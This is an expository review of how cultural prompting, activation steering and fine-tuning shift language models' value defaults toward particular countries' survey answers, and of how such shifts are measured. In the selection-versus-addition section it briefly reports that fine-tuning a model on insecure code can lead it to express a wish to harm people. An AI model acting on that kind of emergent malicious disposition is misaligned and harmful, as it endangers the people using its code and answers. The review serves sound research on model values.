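# Cultural Prompting, Activation Steering and Fine-Tuning as Ways to Shift a Language Model's Value Defaults

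## Value defaults and the three ways to move them

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions about religion, authority and family as well as questions of fact. Questions about values have no answer key, but survey organisations have asked people in over a hundred countries the same ones, and the answers differ by country. Researchers can therefore give a model the survey questions and see which country's answers it most closely matches. They have also looked for ways to move a model's answers closer to a chosen country's by changing the text the model receives, the computation it performs on that text, or the model itself.

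One question in the Pew Global Attitudes Survey is whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. Among Indian respondents, 30% answered "very good" and 17% "very bad", compared with 4% and 63% of Americans. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026) gave several models this question without mentioning any country and recorded the probability each model assigned to each option. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B assigned 99% to "very bad", and Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian users, assigned 98%. Llama's distribution is far more uniform than either population's, but it is closer to the American one, since about 36% of Americans would have to change their answers to match it, compared with about 82% of Indians.

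A model's *value default* is the set of answers it gives to value questions when nothing in the input names a culture or asks for a role. The best-known measurement of one uses the World Values Survey, an international survey with questions such as "How important is God in your life?", answered on a scale from one to ten. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) put that question and nine others to five OpenAI models, including GPT-4o in a later extension, and placed the answers on a two-dimensional map of national values. They told each model only that it was an average human being, which is a minimal role, so the result approximates a default. All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

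Newer models show a similar lean. *DiSCo* (2026) asked six models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, to choose among options tied to twelve cultures, without any information about the user. The models chose British or American options about 35% of the time, compared with 17% for an even spread. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) also found the Western clustering in American, European, Chinese and Saudi–Chinese models, but attributed it more to the instrument, which projects answers to ten English questions onto a map, than to the training data. *DiSCo* reached a comparable result with a different kind of test, which makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to one questionnaire. The direction of the default is fairly well replicated, but its size and cause are much less certain.

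### Where a default could come from

A developer first trains a model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. This stage is called *pretraining*, and it produces a *base model*. Predicting human text well requires some model of the people who write it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that to continue an argument on a web forum, a base model has to simulate the participants, including their goals and dispositions. It will also write different things about the importance of God when continuing a sermon than when continuing a secular newspaper column. So pretraining can affect a default by making some kinds of speaker more probable, or easier to imitate well. It is less clear that a base model has a single default, because its answer depends so much on what sort of document the question seems to come from.

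Developers then train the base model further to answer as an assistant, which makes it an *instruction-tuned model*, the kind that most studies of cultural values test. This post-training usually has two parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example responses to instructions. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better than the other. *Fine-tuning* in general means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. A government or company can fine-tune a model again after the original developer has finished, using data from or about its own country. Each round of training is a chance to settle which speaker the model answers as when the user has not specified one.

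There is evidence that post-training sets a model's values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned base models on public instruction data and tracked their stances on contested topics at successive checkpoints. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first 9% of training. The same base model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of task-oriented examples, moved 15 points toward supporting immigration. Subsequent preference optimisation on standard datasets changed little, because the preferred and rejected responses in those datasets express nearly the same values.

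Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared the base and chat versions of seven open models on invented disputes between countries. In one, a country shoots down another's military aircraft, and the model must choose which side acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. Post-training moved six of the seven families in the direction one would expect from where the developer is based. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, for example, went from no significant preference in its base version to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour in its chat version. Seven families is a small sample, and Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a base model may hold leanings that a forced choice between two letters does not reveal. Siding with a country in a dispute also differs from sharing its people's values, such as their views on divorce.

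Two further comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models suggest that post-training has no uniform effect. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked models questions in twelve languages whose answers depend on an unstated country, such as the legal drinking age. In the eleven languages other than English, models gave the American answer about half the time, while overlap between countries' facts would account for only 26% of answers. This American lean was stronger after instruction tuning. These questions test assumptions about facts, though. *Whose Norms?* (2026) set cultural norms against personal preferences and found that instruction tuning moved Llama toward personal preference, but DeepSeek and Mistral toward the norm.

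Pretraining also affects value defaults. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which developers build from existing language models and use to score candidate responses during preference optimisation. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, reward models built on Llama favoured words such as "freedom" more than those built on Google's Gemma, which leaned toward "love". The difference held when the preference data and training procedure were identical, and the researchers also found it in the word probabilities of the pretrained models. This is consistent with Bladon and Bent's near-neutral base models, because a base model can favour one family of words over another without having a settled view on who was right about the aircraft. A released model's default probably comes from both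 stages, which leaves open what a later attempt to move it does.

### Input, activations, weights

*Cultural prompting* changes only the input text. Tao and colleagues replaced their neutral instruction with one telling the model to answer as an average human being born and living in a named country. The model predicts its answer from text that includes this instruction, so answers typical of that country become more likely, provided the model has learned what is typical there. Some researchers use *anthropological prompting*, which also has the model reason through a persona's circumstances, using concepts from ethnography, before it answers. Anyone can use a prompt, and its effect ends with the conversation. A company can also put one in the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes every user's message, where it affects all of the company's users, most of whom will never see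 it.

*Activation steering* leaves the text alone and intervenes in the computation. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which the next layer takes as input. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, recast survey questions as dilemmas with two options. The question of how important religion is became a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones, which an employee may support or oppose. They ran each dilemma through the model twice, once with the secular option attached and once with the traditional one, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Averaging the differences over many dilemmas gives a steering vector *v*. When the model later answers a new question, the operator adds a multiple of that vector to the activations *h*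 at chosen layers:

*h′* = *h* + *αv*

The coefficient *α* sets the strength of the steering. The dilemmas don't mention any country, so the vector runs from traditional to secular values. Dang and colleagues chose *α* for each target country by checking which setting brought the model closest to that country's survey position.

Steering requires access to the model's activations, which ordinary users of commercial chatbots do not have. Developers can steer their own models without retraining them, and anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published for download, can do the same. Steering affects everyone who uses the system until the operator removes the vector.

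*Local fine-tuning* changes the model's weights, the learned parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. The trainer supplies examples from or about one country, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to make the desired responses more probable. Afterwards, that copy of the model behaves in the new way for every user, without an instruction or a steering vector. Fine-tuning requires data, computing power, expertise and weights that one is allowed to train. Tao and colleagues preferred prompting partly because the resources that fine-tuning demands make it "accessible to only a few".

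The three methods differ greatly in the resources they require and the permanence of their effects. Fine-tuning requires the most resources and is permanent, but an influential idea about post-training implies that it may not change the model much more deeply than the other two.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea comes from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which calls it the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, the paper's word for post-training, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can already produce many kinds of text, including helpful answers, and post-training selects the kind that users will get.

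Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if alignment is mostly a matter of style, a small set of examples should be enough, and they tested this. They fine-tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and responses, 750 of them from sources such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, without preference optimisation. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated its response as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and they generally preferred it to a model fine-tuned from the same base on 52,000 examples.

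Researchers dispute how far this result about chat responses generalises. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) argues that the experiments behind it mostly tested conversational style, where superficial changes make a large difference, and left it unclear whether post-training improves abilities such as reasoning. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to isolate and measure the superficial part of alignment. It found that this part was large, especially for safety and avoiding toxic language, but did not account for all of alignment.

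The original statement of the superficial alignment hypothesis covers knowledge, capabilities and formats, but not values. To predict anything about values from it, one has to assume that a base model learns to answer as people in Jordan tend to answer from its training text, much as it learns French. If so, instruction tuning made some other way of answering the default, and fine-tuning on Jordanian data only has to make the Jordanian way the default instead. But a sentence naming Jordan might elicit it just as well, and so might a vector added to the activations. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026), which later defined the hypothesis formally, treats a well-designed prompt, a handful of examples and a change to a few parameters as alternative ways of supplying the same small amount of missing information.

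The prediction is that a small intervention should move a model's answers toward a country's survey answers by most of the distance that fine-tuning does. Both methods may still fall short. For example, if the pretraining text contained little by or about Jordanians, both should stop short of Jordan's survey answers, at roughly the same place. The prediction also doesn't apply to every prompt, since a badly worded one can fail to bring out an ability that the model has.

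### Selection or addition

The *selection account* is the view that local fine-tuning mainly makes permanent a character that the base model could already produce. Marks and two colleagues at Anthropic give the fullest statement of the thinking behind it, though they were writing about AI assistants in general. In their model, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. They also describe a stricter version, in which fine-tuning works like updating on evidence, and each training example shifts probability toward the characters who would respond that way. Applied to values, this means a few thousand Jordanian answers would hint that the speaker is Jordanian, just as a one-line prompt does.

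Marks and colleagues use this to explain some odd results. For example, training a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a wish to harm people, although nothing in the training data mentions harming anyone. This is less surprising if the examples are evidence about a character, because someone who slips security holes into other people's software is more likely to be malicious in other ways. By the same reasoning, training a model on a country's answers about religion should also shift its answers about family, toward the views that tend to accompany those religious answers among the people it learned from.

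On the rival account, fine-tuning adds dispositions that the model did not have. The base model may have been trained on text that describes Jordanians as religious and still have no reliable tendency to weigh a daughter's job abroad against her duties at home as a family in Amman would. A prompt cannot elicit a tendency the model lacks, but enough training examples might create one. If so, fine-tuning on good local data should outperform even the best prompt, and its lead should grow with the data. This account has some general support. Marks and colleagues think the strict version of their own view is too strong for the evidence, and they cite work by Donoway and colleagues in which small pretrained models, fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles, seem to have acquired the skill from scratch. It is an empirical question whether fine-tuning adds values in the same way or draws on what the model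 already has, as with tone of voice.

The answer may affect how a good deal of public money is spent. Few countries train large models from scratch, and many adapt a foreign one. Of the Indian models that Agarwal and colleagues examined, Airavata and Gajendra are fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2, Aryabhatta of Google's Gemma, and Sarvam-M of a model from the French company Mistral. If the selection account is right, the foreign developer's pretraining text has already limited how well such a model can answer as an Indian respondent would. More fine-tuning of the usual kind would not raise that limit, so a ministry would do better to choose its base model carefully or pay to have Indian text included in someone's pretraining. Christian and colleagues argue on similar grounds that choosing a base model means choosing values as well as performance. If the rival account is right, the base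 model matters less, and spending money on good local examples achieves something that no prompt can.

Even if the selection account is right, fine-tuning could be worth paying for, because most people who ask an assistant about a wedding or a quarrel with their parents won't first state their nationality. But a system prompt also reaches those people, at almost no cost, so the ministry would have to show what its training run added beyond a system prompt.

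## How a shift toward a country's values is measured

To show that a prompt or a fine-tuning run moved a model toward Jordan's values, researchers have to compare the model's answers before and after the change with those of Jordanians. This comparison involves many small choices, some of which can change a score by more than the difference between two countries.

### Where the human answers come from

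Most researchers take their human answers from the World Values Survey (WVS), which has completed seven waves since 1981. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) uses the latest wave, which covers 66 countries and regions. Each country has to survey a representative sample of at least 1,200 adults. The organisers provide the questionnaire in every language that at least 15% of a country's population speaks as a first language.

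Tao and colleagues placed OpenAI's models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which is named after the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel and uses ten of the survey's questions. The questions cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, goals for the country and the qualities that children should learn at home. Answers to them tend to go together. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combinations of answers along which respondents differ most, and the two strongest become the map's axes. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance and environmental protection. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values. In Tao and colleagues' reconstruction, the two axes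 accounted for 39% of the variation in the answers, so two people at the same position on the map can still disagree about a lot.

Other studies use the Values Survey Module of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist. Its 24 questions yield scores on six dimensions, including individualism versus collectivism and "power distance", the acceptance of unequal power. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell grouped 65 countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then on only some of them. Groupings based on only a few dimensions matched the full grouping little better than chance. A model that matches a country on individualism may therefore differ from it on all the other dimensions.

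GlobalOpinionQA is much broader, with 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the WVS. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. For each question, it records the percentage of people in each country who chose each option, so it preserves the disagreement within a country that the map loses by reducing each country to a single point.

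### From ten answers to a distance

To place a model on the map, Tao and colleagues asked each question with ten wordings of the instruction, replacing "average human being" with phrases such as "typical person" and "world citizen". The model could reply only with a score or an option. Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the procedure on open-weight models and set out the steps as formulas. Let *x* be the model's ten answers, coded as numbers. For each question, one subtracts the human mean *μ* and divides by the human standard deviation *σ*:

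*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

This puts a ten-point question about God and a four-point question about national pride on the same footing. A table of weights *W*, which comes entirely from the human data, then turns the ten standardised answers into two scores, *s* = *Wz*. A final rescaling matches them to the published map:

horizontal position = 1.81 *s*₁ + 0.38

vertical position = 1.61 *s*₂ − 0.01

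The researchers average the resulting points over the different wordings. If the model ends up at (*a*, *b*) and the country is at (*p*, *q*), the Euclidean distance between them is the length of a straight line on the map:

*d* = √((*a* − *p*)² + (*b* − *q*)²)

### Comparing whole distributions

An average can match a country without resembling anyone in it. If half of a population rated the importance of God at 1 and the other half at 10, the average would be 5.5, and a model that always answered 5 or 6 would look almost perfect. Durmus and colleagues avoid this by comparing the model's distribution over the options, *P*, with the country's, *Q*. They use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, *M*:

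distance = √(½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all options of *P* log(*P*/*M*), which is zero when *P* and *M* are identical. With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen–Shannon distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no option in common. Durmus and colleagues subtract this distance from 1 to get a similarity score, then average the scores over the questions.

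This measure ignores the order of the options. Suppose everyone in a country chooses "agree". A model that always chooses "strongly agree" and a model that always chooses "strongly disagree" both get the maximum distance of 1. Liu and colleagues instead use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far along the scale the model's answers would have to move to match the country's. On a four-point scale, the first model is one step away and the second is two.

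Researchers also obtain the model's distribution in several ways. Durmus and colleagues end their prompt with an opening bracket, so that the model's next output should be an option's letter, and read the probability the model assigns to each letter. This takes a single pass through the model, but it requires access to the probabilities and measures the answer before the model has written any reasoning. Other researchers generate many replies and count how often each option is chosen. Liu and colleagues ask the model to state a percentage for each option, because Meister and colleagues had found that stated percentages worked better than either of the other methods.

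The measured distance between a model and a country can depend heavily on how the model's answers are generated and which metric is used. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) gave 143 World Values Survey questions to several small models and calculated the mean squared difference between their answers and national averages. When a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model reasoned before answering and Libovický sampled its replies, it differed from Americans by 0.022, about as much as Western countries differ from one another. When it generated only the most probable text, the difference rose to 0.188. For comparison, Germans and Iranians, the furthest apart of the populations compared, differ by 0.069. Across the experiments, mean squared difference had a correlation of only 0.465 with another metric, KL divergence.

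### Gap closure

To compare interventions, it helps to express the change in distance as a share of the original gap:

gap closure = 1 − (distance after / distance before)

A closure of 100% means the model has reached the country's position, and a negative closure means it has moved further away. The ratio becomes unstable when the original gap is small. In Tao and colleagues' data, for example, telling GPT-4o to answer as a Finn increased its distance from Finland from 0.20 to 2.43, a closure of about −1,100%. An average of closures that includes such a country is not very informative, so it is better to average the distances before calculating closure.

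Closure also doesn't measure the direction of a shift. In a hypothetical example, a model's default is at (1, 0.5) and a country is at (−1, −1), so the distance between them is 2.5. A prompt moves the model to (−0.5, 0.2), while fine-tuning moves it to (0.2, −0.5). Both leave the model 1.3 from the country, so closure is the same even though the model moved in different directions.

| | Position | Distance to country | Gap closure |
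|---|---|---|---|
| Default | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | – |
| Prompted | (−0.5, 0.2) | 1.3 | 48% |
| Fine-tuned | (0.2, −0.5) | 1.3 | 48% |

The prompt and fine-tuning are equally successful by this measure, but their results are 0.99 apart, about three quarters of the remaining distance between either result and the target country's position. The prompt closed most of the gap on the survival versus self-expression axis but left the model nearly as secular as before. Fine-tuning closed two thirds of the gap on the traditional versus secular axis and less than half of the gap on the survival versus self-expression axis.

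Equal closure is therefore weak evidence that a prompt and a fine-tuning run produced the same character, as the selection account requires. Measuring the distance between the two results directly would give stronger evidence. Comparing them question by question would be better still, because quite different sets of ten answers can map to the same point.

A model can also move a long way without getting much closer to a country's values, so the size of a movement doesn't measure its success. In the example, the prompt moved the model 1.53 units but brought it only 1.2 units closer to the country. The difference can be much larger in real cases. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) found that prompts asking models to forecast the answers of people in Britain, Canada and the United States changed the models' answers substantially but often improved alignment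 only a little. The models' defaults were already close to those countries, and the small, selective corrections that remained were harder to make than a large move toward a country such as India.

### False shifts and the wrong-country control

A model can move closer to a country's answers for reasons unrelated to that country, such as becoming less confident. Post-trained models often put nearly all their probability on one option, while real populations are divided. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, the model that Durmus and colleagues tested gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. Anything that made this model less certain would have moved it closer to both populations. Similarly, spreading Llama's 99% for "very bad" on military rule over the other options would bring it much closer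 to Indian respondents, without any information about India.

Mid-scale answers have a similar effect on the map. Under the rescaling formula, a model that gave the average human answer to all ten questions would sit at (0.38, −0.01). That is 1.70 units from the invented country above, so a method that only pushed the model to the global average would achieve a closure of 32%, two thirds of what the prompt and the fine-tuning achieved. This could happen in practice, since *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries sat close together, near the middle of almost every Hofstede dimension, and adjusted its score for this tendency.

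Liu and colleagues address the problem by testing whether the model matches each country better than the average human distribution does. DeepSeek-R1 scored high on alignment with Chile, at 0.895 out of 1, but the average human distribution matched Chile even better. By this standard, the model was under-aligned with most countries.

Refusals can distort a score by removing the hardest questions. When prompted to answer as a Libyan, GPT-3.5-turbo refused to rate how justifiable homosexuality is under all ten prompt wordings. Tao and colleagues needed answers to all ten survey questions to place a country, so they had to drop Libya from that part of the analysis. A study that averages over only the questions the model answered could report a better match because the model had stopped answering the contested ones. Option order can also produce a false shift. If fine-tuning makes a model more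 likely to pick the first option, and a question about religion lists "very important" first, the model will look more religious.

The best general check is a *wrong-country control*, in which the researcher gives the method another country's data, keeps everything else the same, and measures the distance to the original target. If fine-tuning on Jordanian answers closes 48% of the gap to Jordan, and fine-tuning on the same number of Vietnamese answers closes 40% of it, then most of the gain comes from what the datasets share, such as less extreme answers or practice with the survey's format. Only 8 points depend on the data being Jordanian. The choice of wrong country matters, because Egyptian data might do nearly as well as Jordanian data if the two countries have similar values. It makes sense to try both a random country and a distant one.

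A version of this control that takes less compute keeps the model's answers and scores them against randomly reassigned countries. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) used both versions, and the right country's profile barely outperformed a wrong one. The control would not catch every false shift. For example, GPT-3.5-turbo's refusals depended on which country the prompt named.

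### How stable the answers are

All of these measures assume that a model's answer to a survey question reflects something about the model and not just how the question was asked. Khan and colleagues tested this on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options, and separately had the models reply with a number instead of the option's text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

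Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, distinguished more finely between kinds of prompt change. For each question, they calculated the share of prompt variants that produced the model's most common answer. On three sets of value and opinion questions, including the WVS, this share was 0.888 across paraphrases but only 0.328 across option orders. Reordering also changed answers to factual questions, though less, with a share of 0.485. The paper identifies the models only by family (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen), so it is unclear how far the result applies to the newest ones.

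This makes Tao and colleagues' ten wordings less reassuring than they seem. The wordings changed only the description of the respondent, and models handle paraphrase fairly well. Durmus and colleagues did shuffle the answer options, and they report that their main conclusions held. A conclusion about which countries a model resembles can hold even when many individual answers change, because some of the errors cancel out over thousands of questions, but far fewer would cancel out over ten questions.

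*Measuring the Machine* (2026) asked each WVS question in 6 to 20 ways. Even capitalising "God" sometimes changed a single answer, but combining the answers gave more stable results. The paper also found that models could not reliably spread probabilities over ten-point scales, which three of the map's ten questions use. *QSTN* (2025) describes software that automatically reverses the options, removes "don't know" or deletes the middle category, so these checks now take little work. There is also some evidence of stability. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found that the answers of nine open-weight models depended more on the model than on the wording of the prompt, and that the patterns held when the order changed. But they asked about flights, restaurants and consumer products, on which a model may have clearer preferences than on abortion.

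Researchers disagree more about forced choices. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the value of lives in 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others when it had no neutral option, much as *Utility Engineering* (2025) had reported, but chose the neutral option every time it was offered. *Utility Engineering* defends forced choices on the ground that a model with no preference between two options may always pick the one labelled A. Averaging over both orders turns this habit into an even split, which correctly describes indifference, and the averaged answers better predicted the model's other choices.

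That is a good reason to average over orders, but it does not show that a model would normally give the answer it was forced to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models for their stated preferences and let them answer equal preference or "depends", and they chose one of those two answers between 48% and 100% of the time. A forced choice can reveal a slight lean that users would rarely see.

Bias in the measurement is somewhat less of a problem when comparing interventions than when describing defaults, because a bias that stays the same before and after an intervention affects both measurements and partly cancels out. Less of it cancels out with fine-tuning on survey questions, which may change how a model handles the format as well as what it answers.

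Khan and colleagues also found that models prompted to answer as people from a given country were further from human respondents than the populations of different countries were from each other. The distance was 6.14 times as large with a standard prompt and 1.94 times as large with an optimised one. Averaging may explain some of this gap, because national averages are rarely extreme and so tend to lie close together, whereas a model's single answers can fall anywhere on the scale. The drop from 6.14 to 1.94 suggests that much of the gap was due to the prompt.

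Even better averages don't show how answers relate to one another. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society are also more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický tested whether models reproduce such links by comparing the correlations between answers across repeated runs with those across human respondents. The Mistral setup that matched American averages best was 1.62 away from the American pattern of correlations, while the human populations were between 0.64 and 0.95 from one another. Its answers were too strongly correlated, as if every respondent followed the same few principles. A model that has taken on a Jordanian character should reproduce the connections between Jordanians' opinions as well as the opinions themselves.

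### Variation within a country

Even a perfect measure of a model's distance from a country's average would not show whom the model resembles. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults was morally acceptable. By default, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When told to answer as a Russian would, it raised this to 73.9%, although only about 31% of Russians chose that answer and 42% chose "morally acceptable". The prompt moved the model in the right direction but far past the Russian figure, to a stereotype that doesn't fit most Russians.

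*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) found that models told to answer as a member of a culture matched some of its demographic groups better than others, and that the best-matched group varied between cultures and sometimes between models. Two interventions could therefore close the gap to a country's average by the same amount while imitating different parts of its population, for instance devout older people in one case and urban graduates in the other. A comparison with the national average would not reveal this difference. The paper also found that prompts which improved alignment on Hofstede's questionnaire did not consistently improve it on open-ended questions.

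## Prompts that only name a country or culture

A prompt that asks a model to answer as someone born and living in Jordan identifies one of the 107 countries that Tao and colleagues tested, but it contains no information about how Jordanians answer questions about God, divorce and national pride. If the model's answers still move toward those of Jordanians, it must have learned something about them in training. Prompts that include survey profiles are weaker evidence of such learning, because the model may only be repeating the profile.

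The form this learning takes is less clear. Someone who has read a lot about Jordan may be able to predict how Jordanians would answer a survey without being able to pass for Jordanian. The selection account requires the model to have a Jordanian character available, but a model could answer a survey question correctly using either such a character or only information about Jordanians. The account also concerns what a base model can produce, whereas the studies below tested instruction-tuned models, which may have learned some of their information about countries after pretraining.

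### The first large test

Tao and colleagues' study is still the broadest. They measured the defaults of five OpenAI models, then repeated the ten map questions, naming each of the 107 countries and territories in the prompt. They used the same ten wordings both times, except with GPT-3, which OpenAI withdrew before they could test more than one. They report the average distance between the model and each country, from which readers can calculate gap closure.

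| Model | Distance, no country named | Distance, country named | Gap closure | Countries that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 12% | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 16% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 39% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 35% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 35% | 71.0% |

Naming the country worked much better from GPT-4 onwards, perhaps because those models contained more information about each country or followed the instruction more closely. OpenAI released the newest of the five in May 2024 and has since replaced them all, so the figures serve best as a historical baseline. Even with the country named, GPT-4o was on average 1.57 units from its target, about the distance between the model's default and Uruguay.

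The averages hide large differences between countries. Naming Jordan cut GPT-4o's distance from that country from 4.10 to 0.36, or 91%. Jordan was the country furthest from the model's default, so merely giving more moderate answers would probably have left the model well short of it. But naming Switzerland increased the distance from 0.45 to 2.48, and naming Luxembourg increased it from 0.59 to 2.72. GPT-4o therefore imitated Jordanians far better than the Swiss when prompted. As with Finland, the default was already so close to Switzerland and Luxembourg that the prompt could hardly have improved on it, but that doesn't explain why the answers moved about two units further away. Closeness to the default also doesn't explain the result for Taiwan, where the distance started at 2.40 and rose to 3.94.

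GPT-3 improved for more countries than GPT-4o did, but it closed only a third as much of the gap. Even a slight narrowing of the gap counts as an improvement, so the share of countries showing improvement is a poor measure of how well a prompt works.

### Newer models and other questionnaires

The effect extends beyond OpenAI's commercial models. Eren and colleagues tested five open-weight models from Meta, Google and OpenAI, putting "You are a citizen of" and the country's name before each question. The distances fell for all five models, though some countries remained far away.

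Results on Hofstede's questionnaire were weaker. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave the questionnaire to eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They first named no country, then used a system prompt naming China, France, India, Iran, Japan or the United States. They collected 50 sets of answers for each combination of model and country, calculated scores on Hofstede's six dimensions, and added up the differences from the country's real scores.

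Naming the country reduced the total distance over the six countries for seven of the eight models. The exception was Llama 3.1, which moved further from five of the six countries. DeepSeek-V3.1's total fell 24%, from 1,037 to 792. The paper gives 30.87%, which is the reduction as a share of the later total. GPT-4 had the lowest total with prompting, at 668, which is still an average error of about 19 points per dimension on scales of roughly 0 to 100.

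Asking the models to answer as French people increased their combined distance from France by 14%, and all eight ended up closer to the United States than to France. GPT-5, for example, was 159 points from France and 75 from the United States. The models may barely distinguish French people from Westerners in general, whom they represent as similar to Americans.

The prompt hardly changed the combined distance for Iran, which rose by about 4%. It had worked well for Jordan on the map, but the map and Hofstede's dimensions give the models different starting points. On Hofstede's dimensions, the defaults of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were already close to Iran, so the prompt had less room to improve the match. A result for one country on one questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of how much a model has learned about that country.

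Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, put 63 questions from both surveys to ten models in eleven languages, with and without a named culture. Naming a culture moved the answers somewhat toward those of the corresponding country, but the models still leaned toward the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. This was true of models from American, European and Chinese developers.

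The preprint *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) indicates how strong this lean was by correlating the models' answers to 23 World Values Survey questions with each country's average answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model's answers rise and fall from question to question exactly as the country's do. When an English prompt asked for the answers of an Indian person, the average correlation was 0.20 with Indians' answers and 0.72 with Americans'.

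The same data provide a wrong-country control. The models' average correlation with a country was 0.55 when English prompts named its culture and 0.39 when they named one of the other ten. Most of the resemblance therefore came from things that the countries have in common, or from the models' default. Naming the right culture raised the correlation by 0.31 for Egypt and 0.29 for the Netherlands, but by only 0.02 for Brazil.

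Even the gain for Egypt may not reflect much knowledge of Egyptians. The prompt asked for an Arab person's answers, and the models' responses correlated at 0.48 with those of Egyptians, 0.62 with those of Turks and 0.67 with those of Iranians, although most Turks and Iranians are not Arabs. The comparison isn't exact, because the Egyptian survey omitted four questions about sexual morality. Still, the prompt seems to have elicited a general Middle Eastern character that the models would also have used for several neighbouring countries.

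### Playing a person and predicting one

A prompt can name a country without asking the model to play anyone. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compared several ways of doing this on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, which are much newer than the models Tao and colleagues used. It used 101 World Values Survey questions and 13 pairings of a country with a language, such as Jordan with Arabic and Kenya with English. One prompt gave only the question, in the local language. The others added that the user was from the country, asked the model to answer as if it were from there, or asked how someone from there would answer.

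The table shows the share of the original gap that each prompt closed, calculated from the study's average distances. The baseline is the model's answer in English with no country named.

| Model | Local language only | "I am from…" | "Answer as if you are from…" | "How do you think someone from… would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1% | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
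| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | −11% | −2% | 6% | 11% |

These reductions in the gap can't be compared with GPT-4o's larger 35%, because they are on a different scale. Here the researchers compared a single answer from each model with the country's whole distribution of answers. Since people within a country disagree, no single answer could have closed the gap completely.

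The last two columns compare predicting a person's answer with playing that person. The predictions were closer to the survey for all 13 pairings with GPT-5.4 and Gemini, for 11 with Qwen and for 7 with Claude. At least some models therefore contain more information about a country's values than they express in character.

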